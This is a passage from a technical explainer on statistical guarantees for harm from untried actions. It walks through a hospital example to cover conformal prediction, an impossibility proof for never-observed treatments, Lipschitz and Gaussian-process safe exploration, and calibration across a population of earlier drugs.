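The hospital may be able to calibrate a gate for the risk of a bad outcome, because it observes whether Y(B) exceeded 50 for each patient who receives B. It can count the errors, weight them, and check the bound against later patients. But it never observes whether B left a patient worse off than A would have. A stated error rate for that kind of harm therefore depends on an assumption about how Y(A) and Y(B) are related, and later outcomes may never reveal a mistake in that assumption.

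Limiting bad outcomes also gives some protection against being made worse off. Anyone B pushes above 50 has a bad outcome, so if at most 10% of patients exceed 50 on B, B pushes at most 10% above 50. This does not protect patient 6, whose severity rises from 10 to 40.

It also does not help patient 7, for whom both treatments are bad and B is the better one. For such patients, the hospital can compare how often severity exceeds 50 on B and on A among people with similar records. This comparison does not show who would be worse off, but it uses only quantities that the hospital can estimate from its records if ignorability and overlap hold. The hospital cannot make this comparison for treatment C because it has no records of patients who received it.

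## Why no assumption-free bound exists for a never-observed action

Nobody has received treatment C, but the hospital has thousands of records on A and B and might hope to learn about C from them. It could start by seeking only an upper bound U on the probability that C would harm a patient, where harm means a severity above 50. The hospital may compute U from its records by any method, but it wants U to be at least the true probability for 95% of the sets of records it might have collected. Since it knows nothing about C, it wants this to hold in every possible world, meaning every possible distribution of patients, doctors' choices and outcomes.

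Always setting U = 1 meets the requirement, because no probability exceeds 1. Any other method that is valid with probability at least 1 − α in every possible world must also give U = 1 with probability at least 1 − α in every possible world, even where C is harmless.

### Two worlds with the same records

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in what C does.

| | Harmless world | Harmful world |
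|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed on A | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed on B | 10% | 10% |
| Patients harmed on C | 0% | 100% |
| Patients who have received C | none | none |

1. In the harmful world the true probability of harm from C is 1, so U is valid only when it equals 1. The requirement therefore forces U to equal 1 at least 95% of the time.
2. The records contain no outcomes under C. Everything they do contain has the same distribution in both worlds, so any particular set of records is equally likely in either.
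3. U depends only on the records, so it also has the same distribution in both worlds. In the harmless world, too, it equals 1 at least 95% of the time.

The same comparison works from any starting world, because one can always change what C does and leave everything else the same. It also works for any number of records, so a million more patients on A and B would not help, and neither would a perfect randomised trial of A against B. Even if the hospital added laboratory tests of C to the records, C could still be harmful in some possible world with the same test results.

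U may be lower than 1 in the remaining 5% of cases, but a low value gives no information about C. A method could output U = 0 for a random 5% of record sets and still meet the requirement, and it would output 0 just as often if C harmed everyone.

A range for the severity Y(C) fails in the same way. If every patient on C would have a severity of exactly 73, a valid 90% range would have to contain 73 at least 90% of the time. It must therefore do so in the real world too, because C was never observed and the data would be the same in both cases. The same holds for every other number from 0 to 100, so on average the range covers at least 90% of the scale. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove a theorem of this form for feature values that have probability zero. They point out that a method can do equally well without any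 data by reporting the whole scale with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

If C killed everyone, the upper bound on severity would have to be 100 at least 90% of the time. Because C has never been observed, the data would have the same distribution as they do now, so the bound must be 100 at least that often in reality too. A gate with a limit of 50 therefore blocks C in at least 90% of cases, and it would approve C just as often if C were lethal. Tao and colleagues also filled in unseen outcomes this way in their theorem on treatment effects.

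### Actions that are rare instead of new

A small chance of observing C hardly changes the result. Suppose each of n records has a probability ε of showing C. The harmless and harmful worlds then produce identical records unless at least one patient received C, which has probability at most nε. The probability of any event therefore differs between the two worlds by at most nε, so U equals 1 in the harmless world with probability at least 1 − α − nε. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.0001, nε is 0.1, and a 95% bound must still equal 1 at least 85% of the time in the harmless world.

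With 9,500 records, nε reaches 0.95 and the theorem no longer forces U to equal 1. A useful bound may still be unavailable, because the hospital would expect to have only about one patient on C.

Similar limits apply to rare kinds of case. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility from feature values with probability zero to values whose probability is small compared with 1/n. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) studies records in which some features are missing. With 20 laboratory tests, there are over a million patterns of missing results, so most patterns are rare. If a method guarantees coverage for every pattern under every data distribution, its sets for a pattern that hardly ever occurs are uninformative with probability close to 1 − α or higher.

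Zaffran and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would remove this limit. Informative sets became possible when they assumed both that missingness is unrelated to the features and that it has no bearing on the outcome once the features are known. Neither assumption was enough alone, but together they make patients with a rare pattern comparable to everyone else. An assumption about C would likewise have to connect C to something the hospital has observed.

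### The theorems on conditional coverage

The two-worlds argument is related to, but simpler than, the theorem that prediction sets with conditional coverage in every world are uninformative when features vary continuously. If we treat the action as another feature in each record, like age or blood pressure, a guarantee for C is a guarantee at one value of that feature.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove versions of that theorem for feature values with probability zero. Vovk's version does not apply to values with positive probability, because a method can calibrate only on records with the same value. The hospital can get a separate bound for treatment A this way.

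An exact blood pressure reading also has probability zero if measured finely enough, but the hospital has records of patients with nearly the same reading. Lei and Wasserman explain that grouping similar readings works because each group has a positive probability and so contains repeated observations. The hospital has no records of patients on treatment C. It could group C with B, but every patient in the group would be on B, and coverage for the group would hold even if the range were wrong for everyone who later received C.

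Conditional coverage formally applies only to feature values that can occur, and C has never occurred. The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues handles this case by altering the real distribution, adding a small probability ε of one chosen feature value together with one chosen outcome. For the hospital, this could be a one-in-a-billion chance that a patient receives C and dies. The guarantee must now hold for C, but the chance that 1,000 records reveal the change is at most one in a million. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the prediction set for C must also include death at least 90% of the time under the original distribution.

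### Coverage for every sufficiently large group

Full conditional coverage is out of reach, so *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) considers a weaker target. This target requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of patients that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined.

A simple method reaches this target. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the hospital computes ordinary ranges with an error rate of αδ = 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall on a single group containing 10% of patients, only 5% of that group has a wrong range. The drawback is that everyone gets a wider range, at 99.5% instead of 95%. Barber and colleagues prove that when the features vary continuously, no method can produce ranges that are meaningfully shorter on average.

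The target does not protect patients given C. They make up 0% of the recorded population, which is below every positive δ, so the ranges for all of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Lowering δ does not solve the problem either. If one patient in 10,000 received C, the hospital could set δ = 0.0001. With α = 10%, the simple method would then need an error rate of 0.001%, and ordinary conformal prediction requires 99,999 records for a finite margin at that rate. About ten of those records would be on C. But nine records on C are enough for a finite 90% margin computed from those patients alone, so the weaker target does not reduce the number of C records needed.

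Barber and colleagues find informative methods when the groups are limited to a simple family, such as all groups of patients who resemble one another. For each patient, their method computes a margin for every sufficiently common group that contains the patient and uses the largest. Lee and Ren (2025) show in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that most targets in this literature require coverage on average under various weightings of the features. A weighting that counts only patients on C has nobody to average over, so any range would meet the coverage requirement. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such alternative definitions as a partial way around the original impossibility.

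### What the argument assumes

The two-worlds proof has four premises, and dropping any of them can make an informative bound possible.

1. **The bound must hold in every possible world.** If the hospital can rule out some worlds, the bound needs to be only as high as the worst harm rate in the worlds that remain.
2. **The guarantee is for C in particular.** If the hospital accepts an average over new treatments drawn at random, it can calibrate on earlier treatments, but its bound for C may still be wrong.
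3. **C may be unlike anything tried before.** If C resembles B and similar treatments have similar effects, the records on B can limit the harm from C.
4. **Nobody has observed an outcome under C.** If some patients receive C, the hospital can use their outcomes to compute an ordinary statistical bound.

Suppose pharmacologists can show that C harms at most 30% of patients, but not how its effects relate to those of A or B. The proof still works if the harmful world has a harm rate of 30% instead of 100%, so a 95% bound must be at least 0.3 at least 95% of the time. The hospital could report 0.3 without using its records. To get a bound below 0.3 from those records, it needs an assumption that connects C to A or B.

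*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* considers data from several environments, such as hospitals. It shows that when new environments can vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage for the particular environment at hand, whatever the distribution, must usually return infinite ranges (the proof assumes that all ranges within an environment have the same length). Coverage averaged over randomly drawn environments is achievable, but this may not reassure a patient at an unusual hospital.

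### The cost of certification by trial

The most direct way to get a bound is to try C on patients. If C harms each patient independently with probability p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no harm is observed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a larger p would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n.

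| Trials, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

Certifying that C harms at most one patient in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 patients with none harmed. If one of the 30,000 is harmed, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. A hospital that wanted to allow for one harm would have to plan for about 47,400 patients from the start, since extending a trial until the results look good enough raises the error rate. Vovk gives the general formula, in which the bound is the largest error probability that would produce the observed number of errors or fewer at least 5% of the time. He adds that researchers have found this simple estimate surprisingly hard to improve.

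A treatment can fail this test even if it is safe enough. If C harms one patient in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 trials is only 22%. At one in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%.

Frequent harm shows up much sooner. If C harms one patient in 100, the first case will probably occur within about 70 patients. Certification therefore takes many patients mainly because it has to rule out rare harms. A 90% bound on severity needs far fewer patients, but it allows one in ten to do worse than predicted, which is too many if doing worse could mean dying.

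As with any trial, the bound applies only to patients like the ones who took part. If the hospital follows them for a month, the bound doesn't cover harms that take a year to appear. A separate bound of one in 10,000 for patients with impaired kidneys would require another 30,000 patients, all with impaired kidneys.

The gate would never allow the trial to begin, because its upper bound for the first patient is 100. Someone has to authorise the first uses of C on other grounds.

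### Trials on a substitute

The hospital could first try C in a sandbox, a setting where failures do no damage, such as a computer simulation of patients. Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, and 30,000 without harm give a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the harm rate in the simulation. To apply this bound to patients, the hospital has to assume a limit d on the difference between the simulated harm rate and the real one. The bound for patients is then 0.01% + d. If d is one percentage point, the bound is 1.01%, and more simulations cannot bring it below 1%.

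The two-worlds argument now applies to d, because the simulated results would be the same whether the simulator were right or badly wrong about C. The hospital can compare the simulator's results with real outcomes on A and B, and good agreement would be some reason to trust it. But that agreement supports a value of d for C only if the simulator's errors on C are about as large as its errors on A and B. Animal experiments need a similar assumption about differences between species.

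A trial of C at another hospital is a much closer substitute because its patients are real. If patients with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals, Lei and Candès's weights for another hospital's patients apply. Even then, *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that a finite range with an exact guarantee requires knowing either how the two hospitals' mixes of patients differ or how outcomes depend on the covariates.

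### Whether the theorem is trivial or proves too much

Few people would expect records on A and B alone to reveal what C does, but it is easy to imply by accident that they do. Software with a well-tested conformal step might display a 90% range for C in the same format as its ranges for A and B, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that the 90% guarantee did not hold for C. A doctor who knows the theorem can ask which assumption about C made the range narrower than the whole scale.

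People regularly judge new actions, often well. A pharmacist who has never seen a 101-milligram tablet of a familiar drug expects it to act like the 100-milligram one. This expectation can be reasonable despite the theorem, because the pharmacist's knowledge of how drugs work rules out many possible worlds. The theorem also does not imply that the harmful world is likely, and a doctor may reasonably consider it very improbable that C would harm everyone. But the hospital cannot use the records on A and B alone to establish the error rate of that judgement.

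Even a distribution-free bound depends on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. Without such an assumption, the two-worlds argument applies to treatment A as well. In one world A continues to work as before, and in another it starts harming everyone tomorrow. Today's records are the same in both, so the records alone cannot give the hospital an informative bound for A. This is the philosophical problem of induction. Conformal prediction avoids it by assuming exchangeability, which rules out the world where A changes overnight.

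A and C still differ despite this objection. Exchangeability connects tomorrow's patients on A with thousands of earlier patients on A, but no earlier patients received C. The hospital can also keep checking its bound for A as new outcomes arrive, while it cannot check an assumption about how C affects patients until somebody receives C.

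## Extending a bound from similar actions

Suppose instead that treatment C is a new dose of the drug in treatment B. Every patient on B received 40 mg, and the software now proposes 46 mg. Nobody has had that dose, so C is still a never-observed action, but many outcomes are recorded for the similar dose of 40 mg. If we assume that similar doses do similar harm, we drop the premise that C may be unlike anything tried before.

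### A limit on how fast harm can change

Let h(d) be the probability that dose d harms a patient, where harm again means a severity above 50, and count doses in units of 10 mg. Assume that h changes by at most L per unit. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous and call L its Lipschitz constant. If U is an upper bound on the harm probability at a tested dose d₀, then for every other dose

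h(d) ≤ U + L × |d − d₀|.

If 149 patients take 40 mg and none are harmed, the 95% upper bound at that dose is 0.02. If L is 0.05 and the hospital accepts a harm probability of up to 0.05, the certificate extends (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.6 units in either direction, from 34 to 46 mg, so C just passes. The confidence is still 95% because, if L is correct, the bound at 46 mg can be wrong only when the bound at 40 mg is wrong.

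Treating more patients at 40 mg extends the certified range very little. Even if the hospital knew that 40 mg never harmed anyone, the certificate would end one unit away, at 50 mg. To go further, the hospital has to test a dose near the edge of the certified range and extend the bound from there. If a trial at 46 mg also gives a bound of 0.02, the certificate reaches 52 mg. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5% confidence, which takes 183 patients per dose instead of 149.

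The same reasoning extends a conformal bound on severity. Suppose the upper bound for a patient at 40 mg is 44, with 90% coverage, and no patient's severity rises by more than 1 point per mg. At 46 mg the bound is 44 + 6 = 50, and coverage is still at least 90%. This assumption is stronger than a limit on the harm probability because it relates two potential outcomes of the same patient.

If the hospital understates L, it certifies doses that are too harmful. Suppose the true value is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The harm probability at 46 mg could then be 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, well over the limit, and the hospital should have certified doses only up to 43 mg. It could not detect the error from its records on 40 mg, which would look the same under either value of L.

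### Why the records cannot supply L

Trials at several doses can show that an assumed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the harm probability is 1% at 40 mg and 9% at 50 mg, L must be at least 0.08. If it is 1% at both doses, it could stay at 1% between and above them, or it could jump to 80% at 51 mg because the liver's capacity to break down the drug runs out. Both possibilities would produce the same records, so the two-worlds argument applies to L just as it did to the harm from C.

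Testing more doses narrows the gaps between them, but the curve could still be arbitrarily steep inside any gap. The hospital could estimate the slope from its trials if it assumed a limit on how quickly the slope changes, but it would then need to know that limit.

Pharmacologists sometimes know instead that a higher dose of a drug never does less harm. A bound at 50 mg would then cover every lower dose without any value of L, but it would not cover higher doses. The assumption is also doubtful for the hospital's severity score, which counts damage from the disease too, because too low a dose could leave a patient worse off than 50 mg would.

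### Conformal ranges for a continuous dose

Suppose instead that doctors have given B at many doses between 0 and 50 mg. Hardly any two patients received exactly the same dose, so the probability of any exact dose is zero and the weight 1/e(x) is undefined. The propensity score becomes a density, π(a | x), which measures how concentrated the doses of patients with covariates x are around dose a.

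Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal prediction for causal effects of continuous treatments*, distinguish two questions a doctor might ask. One concerns a shifted dose, such as 5 mg more than each patient would otherwise have received. If the hospital knows the old prescribing rule, it also knows the new one, and it can weight each record by how common its dose is under the new rule compared with the old. Suppose that for one kind of patient, the old rule gives a density of 0.08 at 10 mg and 0.04 at 15 mg. The shift raises the density at 15 mg to 0.08, so a record at 15 mg gets a weight of 0.08 / 0.04 = 2.

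The other question concerns a fixed dose, such as 30 mg for everyone. The new rule then puts all its probability on 30 mg, so its density is infinite there and zero elsewhere, and no ordinary weighting of the old doses can reproduce it. Schröder and colleagues replace this density with a narrow bell curve centred on 30 mg. Records at 29 or 31 mg then count a little less than those at exactly 30 mg, and distant ones hardly count. A narrower curve approximates the fixed dose better but leaves fewer records to calibrate on. The width is one of the quantities their procedure optimises.

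To find the margin, the procedure tries an error score for the new patient and solves an optimisation problem to check whether that score would be too extreme among the weighted scores of past patients. It then adjusts the score until it finds the largest one that isn't too extreme.

For the fixed dose, Schröder and colleagues assume that the hospital has to estimate the density. They require a number M such that the estimate divided by the true density always lies between 1/M and M. With M = 2, an estimate of 0.04 means the true density is between 0.02 and 0.08. Someone has to choose M, as with Γ, but M limits errors in estimating how doctors chose doses, whereas Γ limits the influence of unrecorded causes. Errors in the propensity lower the guaranteed coverage in Lei and Candès's method, but here they are meant to widen the range without lowering the stated coverage.

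That guarantee may be too strong. The optimisation uses a single correction factor for all patients, but the assumption allows the error to differ between patients, and those differences distort a weighted ranking. The proof also uses a bell curve of positive width, so it controls coverage averaged over doses near 30 mg. Extending the result to exactly 30 mg requires a further assumption, that the curve relating dose to outcome is sufficiently smooth. Without a number for that smoothness, the hospital cannot calculate how much coverage it might lose at 30 mg.

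The method also assumes ignorability and positivity. Positivity here means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving a dose near the target. The method can therefore bound the harm from a dose of 30.5 mg that nobody received, if there are enough records of slightly lower and higher doses. Positivity fails for a dose of 80 mg if no patient received more than 50 mg.

### Tests against Monte Carlo dropout

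Schröder and colleagues compared their ranges with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Both methods used the same network. Each of the two simulations had one covariate, doses from 0 to 40, and 1,000 calibration records. The results are averages over 50 runs.

For fixed doses and a 95% target, the conformal ranges covered practically every outcome, while dropout covered 2 to 28%. With an 80% target, the conformal ranges covered 83 to 88% and dropout covered 2 to 11%. The conformal ranges were wider and sometimes very unstable. In the second simulation, when every dose rose by 10, their average width was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.85, on an outcome that mostly varied between −1 and 1.

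Dropout is a weak baseline because it captures uncertainty in the network's prediction but largely ignores random variation between patients. Its coverage was higher in a test that combined real gene-expression data from 9,659 cancer patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. It still covered only 79 to 86% of outcomes at a 95% target, compared with 94 to 97% for the conformal method.

Ordinary conformal prediction would be a more informative comparison, but the evidence on it conflicts. Schröder and colleagues report that it failed at every shift and every target, with ranges only 0.0003 wide on average. But the outcomes in their simulations included random noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, so a calibrated 90% range should have been at least about 0.33 wide. The failure may come from how they ran the comparison. In *Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with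 Continuous Treatments* (2024), Verhaeghe, Jonkers and Van Hoecke rebuilt the two simulations and found that ordinary conformal prediction reached the target in both. If this later result is right, the simulations do not show that correcting for the choice of dose was necessary.

Schröder and colleagues also applied their method to 14,719 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They took the duration of mechanical ventilation as the dose and predicted blood pressure afterwards from eight recorded confounders. They had transformed the blood pressure values to make them depend more on the treatment. They could not measure coverage without the counterfactual outcomes, so they plotted ranges for four example patients. The ranges widened at durations that were rare in the data, as they should. Dropout gave narrower ranges, which Schröder and colleagues take as a sign of lower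 coverage, but a narrow range can also be correct. The calculation is feasible on hospital data, but it took about ten times as much computing time as dropout.

### Ranges for the whole dose–response curve

A doctor choosing a dose wants to compare many doses, so Verhaeghe and colleagues aim for a valid range at every dose. They use ordinary weighted conformal prediction, with a weight for each record that combines two factors. The first factor shrinks along a bell curve as the record's dose gets further from the target dose. The second is the inverse of the density, which corrects for how doctors chose doses. The table shows three invented records for a target of 30 mg and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mg.

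| Dose in the record | Closeness to 30 mg | Density of that dose for such patients | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.01 | 61 |
| 36 mg | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The record at 32 mg counts three times as much as the exact match, because such patients rarely received that dose. The new patient's weight is 1/π(30 | x), so the range becomes infinite if similar patients hardly ever received around 30 mg. For a target of 80 mg, every record has a closeness of practically zero, so the range is infinite for everyone. Verhaeghe and colleagues consider infinite ranges useful because they show where the model has no support. They add that such ranges can be too cautious if the model has generalised well, which only new data could confirm.

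They tested the method on a simulation in which the same traits influenced both a patient's dose and their response to it. Ordinary conformal ranges were inaccurate at doses that similar patients rarely received, while propensity-weighted ranges became much wider there. When records were weighted by density alone, coverage varied a lot between data sets because a few records could carry most of the weight. Adding closeness to the weighting made the calibration records more comparable. The stated aim was coverage at each dose, but each reported figure is an average over 40 doses.

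The guarantee is exact only if the hospital knows the true density, and even then it holds for a neighbourhood of the target dose. But the method is much faster than Schröder and colleagues' procedure, with which Verhaeghe and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would have taken several years instead of hours. The approach has since spread beyond medicine, for example to Earth observation in *GeoDose-CP* (2026).

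### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a machine by trial and error, because some untried settings could wreck it. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with a few settings known to be safe and extends the safe set outwards from them. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to the flight controllers of small drones.

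SafeOpt models safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). A kernel function specifies how similar two settings are. σ(x) is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes the procedure for a safety function q(x), where a negative value means x is unsafe.

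1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Compute the pessimistic estimate μ(x) − βσ(x) for every setting, and treat x as safe if this is at least zero.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might turn out to be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set.
4. Try whichever of these is most uncertain, update the model with the result and return to step 2.

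The number β determines how cautious the procedure is. It depends mainly on B, an assumed upper bound on the complexity of q, as measured by its norm. If q is a sum of bumps with the shape of the kernel, q(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is Σ Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A sharp drop in q requires large bumps of opposite sign close together, which makes the norm large. If B is at least the true norm and the kernel is right, then with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. Without measurement noise, β equals B and this guarantee holds with certainty.

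In a dosing example, q is (50 − average severity)/20, so an average severity of 30 at 40 mg gives q = 1. If there is no noise and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between doses in units of 10 mg, the safe set extends √(ln(1 + 1/B²)) units from the tested dose.

| Assumed bound B | Distance certified from 40 mg |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 mg |
| 2 | 4.7 mg |
| 4 | 2.5 mg |

With this kernel, a function whose norm is at most B never changes by more than B per unit, so B limits the function's slope, as L does, as well as its complexity. If the true norm is 4 but the hospital sets B to 1, it certifies doses more than three times as far away as it should.

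Two features of SafeOpt limit its use in a hospital. First, it certifies a value for each setting, such as a dose, rather than for each patient. In the example that value is average severity, and a dose with a safe average can still harm some of the people who take it. Second, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that SafeOpt is for problems in which decisions do not change the state of the system. But a dose that weakens the kidneys changes how the same patient will respond to the next one.

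### Where the complexity bound comes from

SafeOpt's theorem is correct, but users have seldom met its conditions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive a valid B from the knowledge they usually have. They also report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretical β with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their experiments, both the convenient constants and a B below the true norm led to violations.

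The alternative, LoSBO, returns to the simple certificate. It takes an observed value, subtracts the largest possible measurement error and L times the distance, and checks that the result is above the safety limit. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. Engineers can sometimes obtain L from physics or a detailed simulation. A useful limit on measurement error is harder to obtain for patients. If individual severities can be 40 points above or below the average, and the average at the tested dose is only 20 points under the safety limit, a single typical observation cannot certify any dose as safe.

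*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from data. The method generates random functions that fit the observations, computes the norm of each, and picks a value near the top. According to the paper's theorem, 64 random functions are enough for 99% confidence that the procedure gives a large enough B with 90% probability. The theorem's main assumption is that the norm of the real function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. A drug with an abrupt toxic threshold could violate this assumption, and data collected below the threshold would not reveal the violation. The method worked on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, but these tests cannot establish the assumption for a different system.

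### Allowing a fixed share of unsafe trials

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumptions about q altogether and accept some unsafe trials in return. Their method, Safe-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's search but adjusts β based on observed outcomes. The adjustment comes from online conformal prediction, which corrects its margins after each observed error.

The method keeps a running score of how far unsafe trials exceed the permitted rate. Suppose the plan is for 100 trials, of which at most 10% may be unsafe, and the score starts at zero with an update rate of 2. Each unsafe trial raises the score by about 1.83, and each safe trial lowers it by about 0.17. A higher score means a larger β and a smaller safe set. Once the score reaches 1, β is infinite and the method returns to the settings known to be safe from the beginning. In this example, a single unsafe trial is enough to send it back to those settings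 for the next five trials, after which it may explore again. Because the known settings cannot cause further violations, the score stays bounded, and at most 10 of the 100 trials are unsafe regardless of q.

The method needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a way to check after each trial whether that trial was unsafe. If the measurements are noisy, it also needs a limit on how often large errors occur. It then counts borderline results as unsafe, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

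In a simulation with the correct kernel and a large enough B, SafeOpt caused no violations. Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeOpt and Safe-BOCP with a kernel that didn't match how quickly safety varies. SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials was then above 30% for much of the run, although its target is zero. Safe-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit throughout and found slightly better settings.

This guarantee gives no bound on an action before someone tries it, so it is consistent with the impossibility result for never-observed actions. In the example, β starts at zero, so the method could begin with a lethal dose if the model's best estimate was that the dose was safe. It would then count that trial as one of the ten. The permitted rate can never be zero, and a limit of one violation in 10,000 allows an unsafe trial only if the plan runs to more than 10,000 trials. A guarantee about the average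 may be acceptable for recommending films, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tested, but it does not protect the patient who receives the lethal dose.

Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the method to harm defined as being made worse off. A trial counts as unsafe if the patient's outcome is worse, by more than a set tolerance, than it would have been under standard care. They use a conformal bound for the unseen outcome under standard care, as for past patients with one known outcome. If the bound fails 1% of the time and the total limit is 5%, they leave about 4% for the search. Four such bounds would leave only about 1%.

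Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where they could compute the outcome of the standard policy. The rate of violations stayed below the limit. The method was often more cautious than necessary and fell back on standard care when the tolerance was tight. Avery and colleagues stress that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

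### Actions with no meaningful distance

All these certificates require a distance between actions that the hospital can compute before anyone takes the new action, and harm must change slowly with that distance. For two doses of the same drug, the difference in milligrams plausibly meets both requirements. If C belongs to a new class of drugs, it is unclear what to measure. The hospital could compare chemical structures, but a small change to a molecule can make it act on a different part of the body.

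For example, on a Unix system, `rm -r ~/old` deletes one folder in the user's home directory, but `rm -r ~ /old`, with one extra space, deletes the entire home directory. If distance is the number of characters that differ, one character can raise harm from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 1. If a tested command has a harm bound of 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, the bound then covers only commands within 0.03 characters of it, so it certifies no command except the tested one.

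For any list of distinct actions, L = 1/m is valid, where m is the distance between the closest two, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. But this value allows a completely safe action to have a completely harmful nearest neighbour, so it cannot be used to certify any new action. Calling a distance meaningful amounts to claiming that a much smaller L is also valid.

Describing actions by several features, such as which files a command can change and whether a backup exists, can make a small L more plausible, but each added feature multiplies the number of tests needed. Suppose each feature ranges over 10 units, the distance between two actions is their largest difference on any feature, and each certificate covers actions within 0.6 units of the tested one. Covering the range of one feature then takes 9 tested actions, and covering five features takes 9⁵ = 59,049. At 149 harmless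 trials per action, that is about 8.8 million trials, before allowing for the chance that some of the bounds are wrong. The features can also omit a difference that affects harm. If two drugs match on every recorded feature but only one damages the heart, the distance between them is zero and no finite L is valid.

A program can learn features from data instead. In the film example, Zhang and colleagues describe each film by 20 numbers calculated from the ratings of 200 users, so that films with similar audiences are close together. This gives a useful distance between things that have no natural scale. But a film that nobody has rated has no such numbers, and Zhang and colleagues removed unrated films from the test. Treatment C would also lack these numbers if the hospital placed drugs by their effects on patients.

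Laboratory measurements, such as which proteins a drug binds to, are available before the first patient takes it. The hospital could use them to measure how far C is from existing drugs, but it would still need a value of L for that distance. It could choose one from how much harm differed between earlier drugs with similar measurements, assuming that C is no more of an exception than they were. That treats C as a member of a population of drugs, so any error rate it supports is an average over that population.

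## Calibrating over a population of actions

Suppose C is a new drug, and the hospital has joined a registry with trial results on 40 earlier drugs. Nobody has taken C, but the hospital can keep the outcomes of some earlier drugs out of a model's training and measure the model's errors on those drugs. If C is a random draw from the population that supplied the 40 drugs, those errors give a bound on the harm from C. The hospital does not need to assume a limit on how fast harm changes with distance.

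### Ranking drugs instead of patients

The method is split conformal prediction with drugs in place of patients.

1. Choose 21 of the drugs at random. On these, fit a model that predicts a drug's harm rate (the share of patients whose severity exceeds 50) from its description, such as its chemical structure and the proteins it binds to.
2. For each of the other 19 drugs, predict the harm rate from the description alone, as if nobody had taken the drug yet.
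3. Subtract the prediction from the actual rate. This gives one score per drug, which is positive if the drug was more harmful than predicted.
4. With α = 0.05, the margin is the score at rank 0.95 × 20 = 19, the largest of the 19. Add it to the prediction for C.

If the largest score is 12 percentage points and the model predicts a harm rate of 6% for C, the upper bound is 18%. The bound fails only if C has the largest of the 20 scores. If C and the 19 drugs are exchangeable, the probability of this is 1 in 20, by the same counting proof as for patients.

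This does not contradict the two-worlds argument, because the guarantee applies to a drug drawn at random, not to C in particular. If C harmed everyone, the 18% bound would be wrong.

### How many past actions a bound needs

The margin is finite only if the rank is no larger than the number of calibration drugs, which requires at least (1 − α)/α drugs.

| Tolerated error rate α | Calibration drugs needed |
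|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 |

Data from thousands of patients per drug make each harm rate more accurate, but each drug still contributes only one score. A margin calibrated on the minimum number of drugs is also unreliable. With 19 independently drawn drugs, coverage averages 95% over the sets of drugs the hospital might have had, but there is about a one in seven chance (0.9¹⁹) that the hospital's own margin fails for more than 10% of new drugs.

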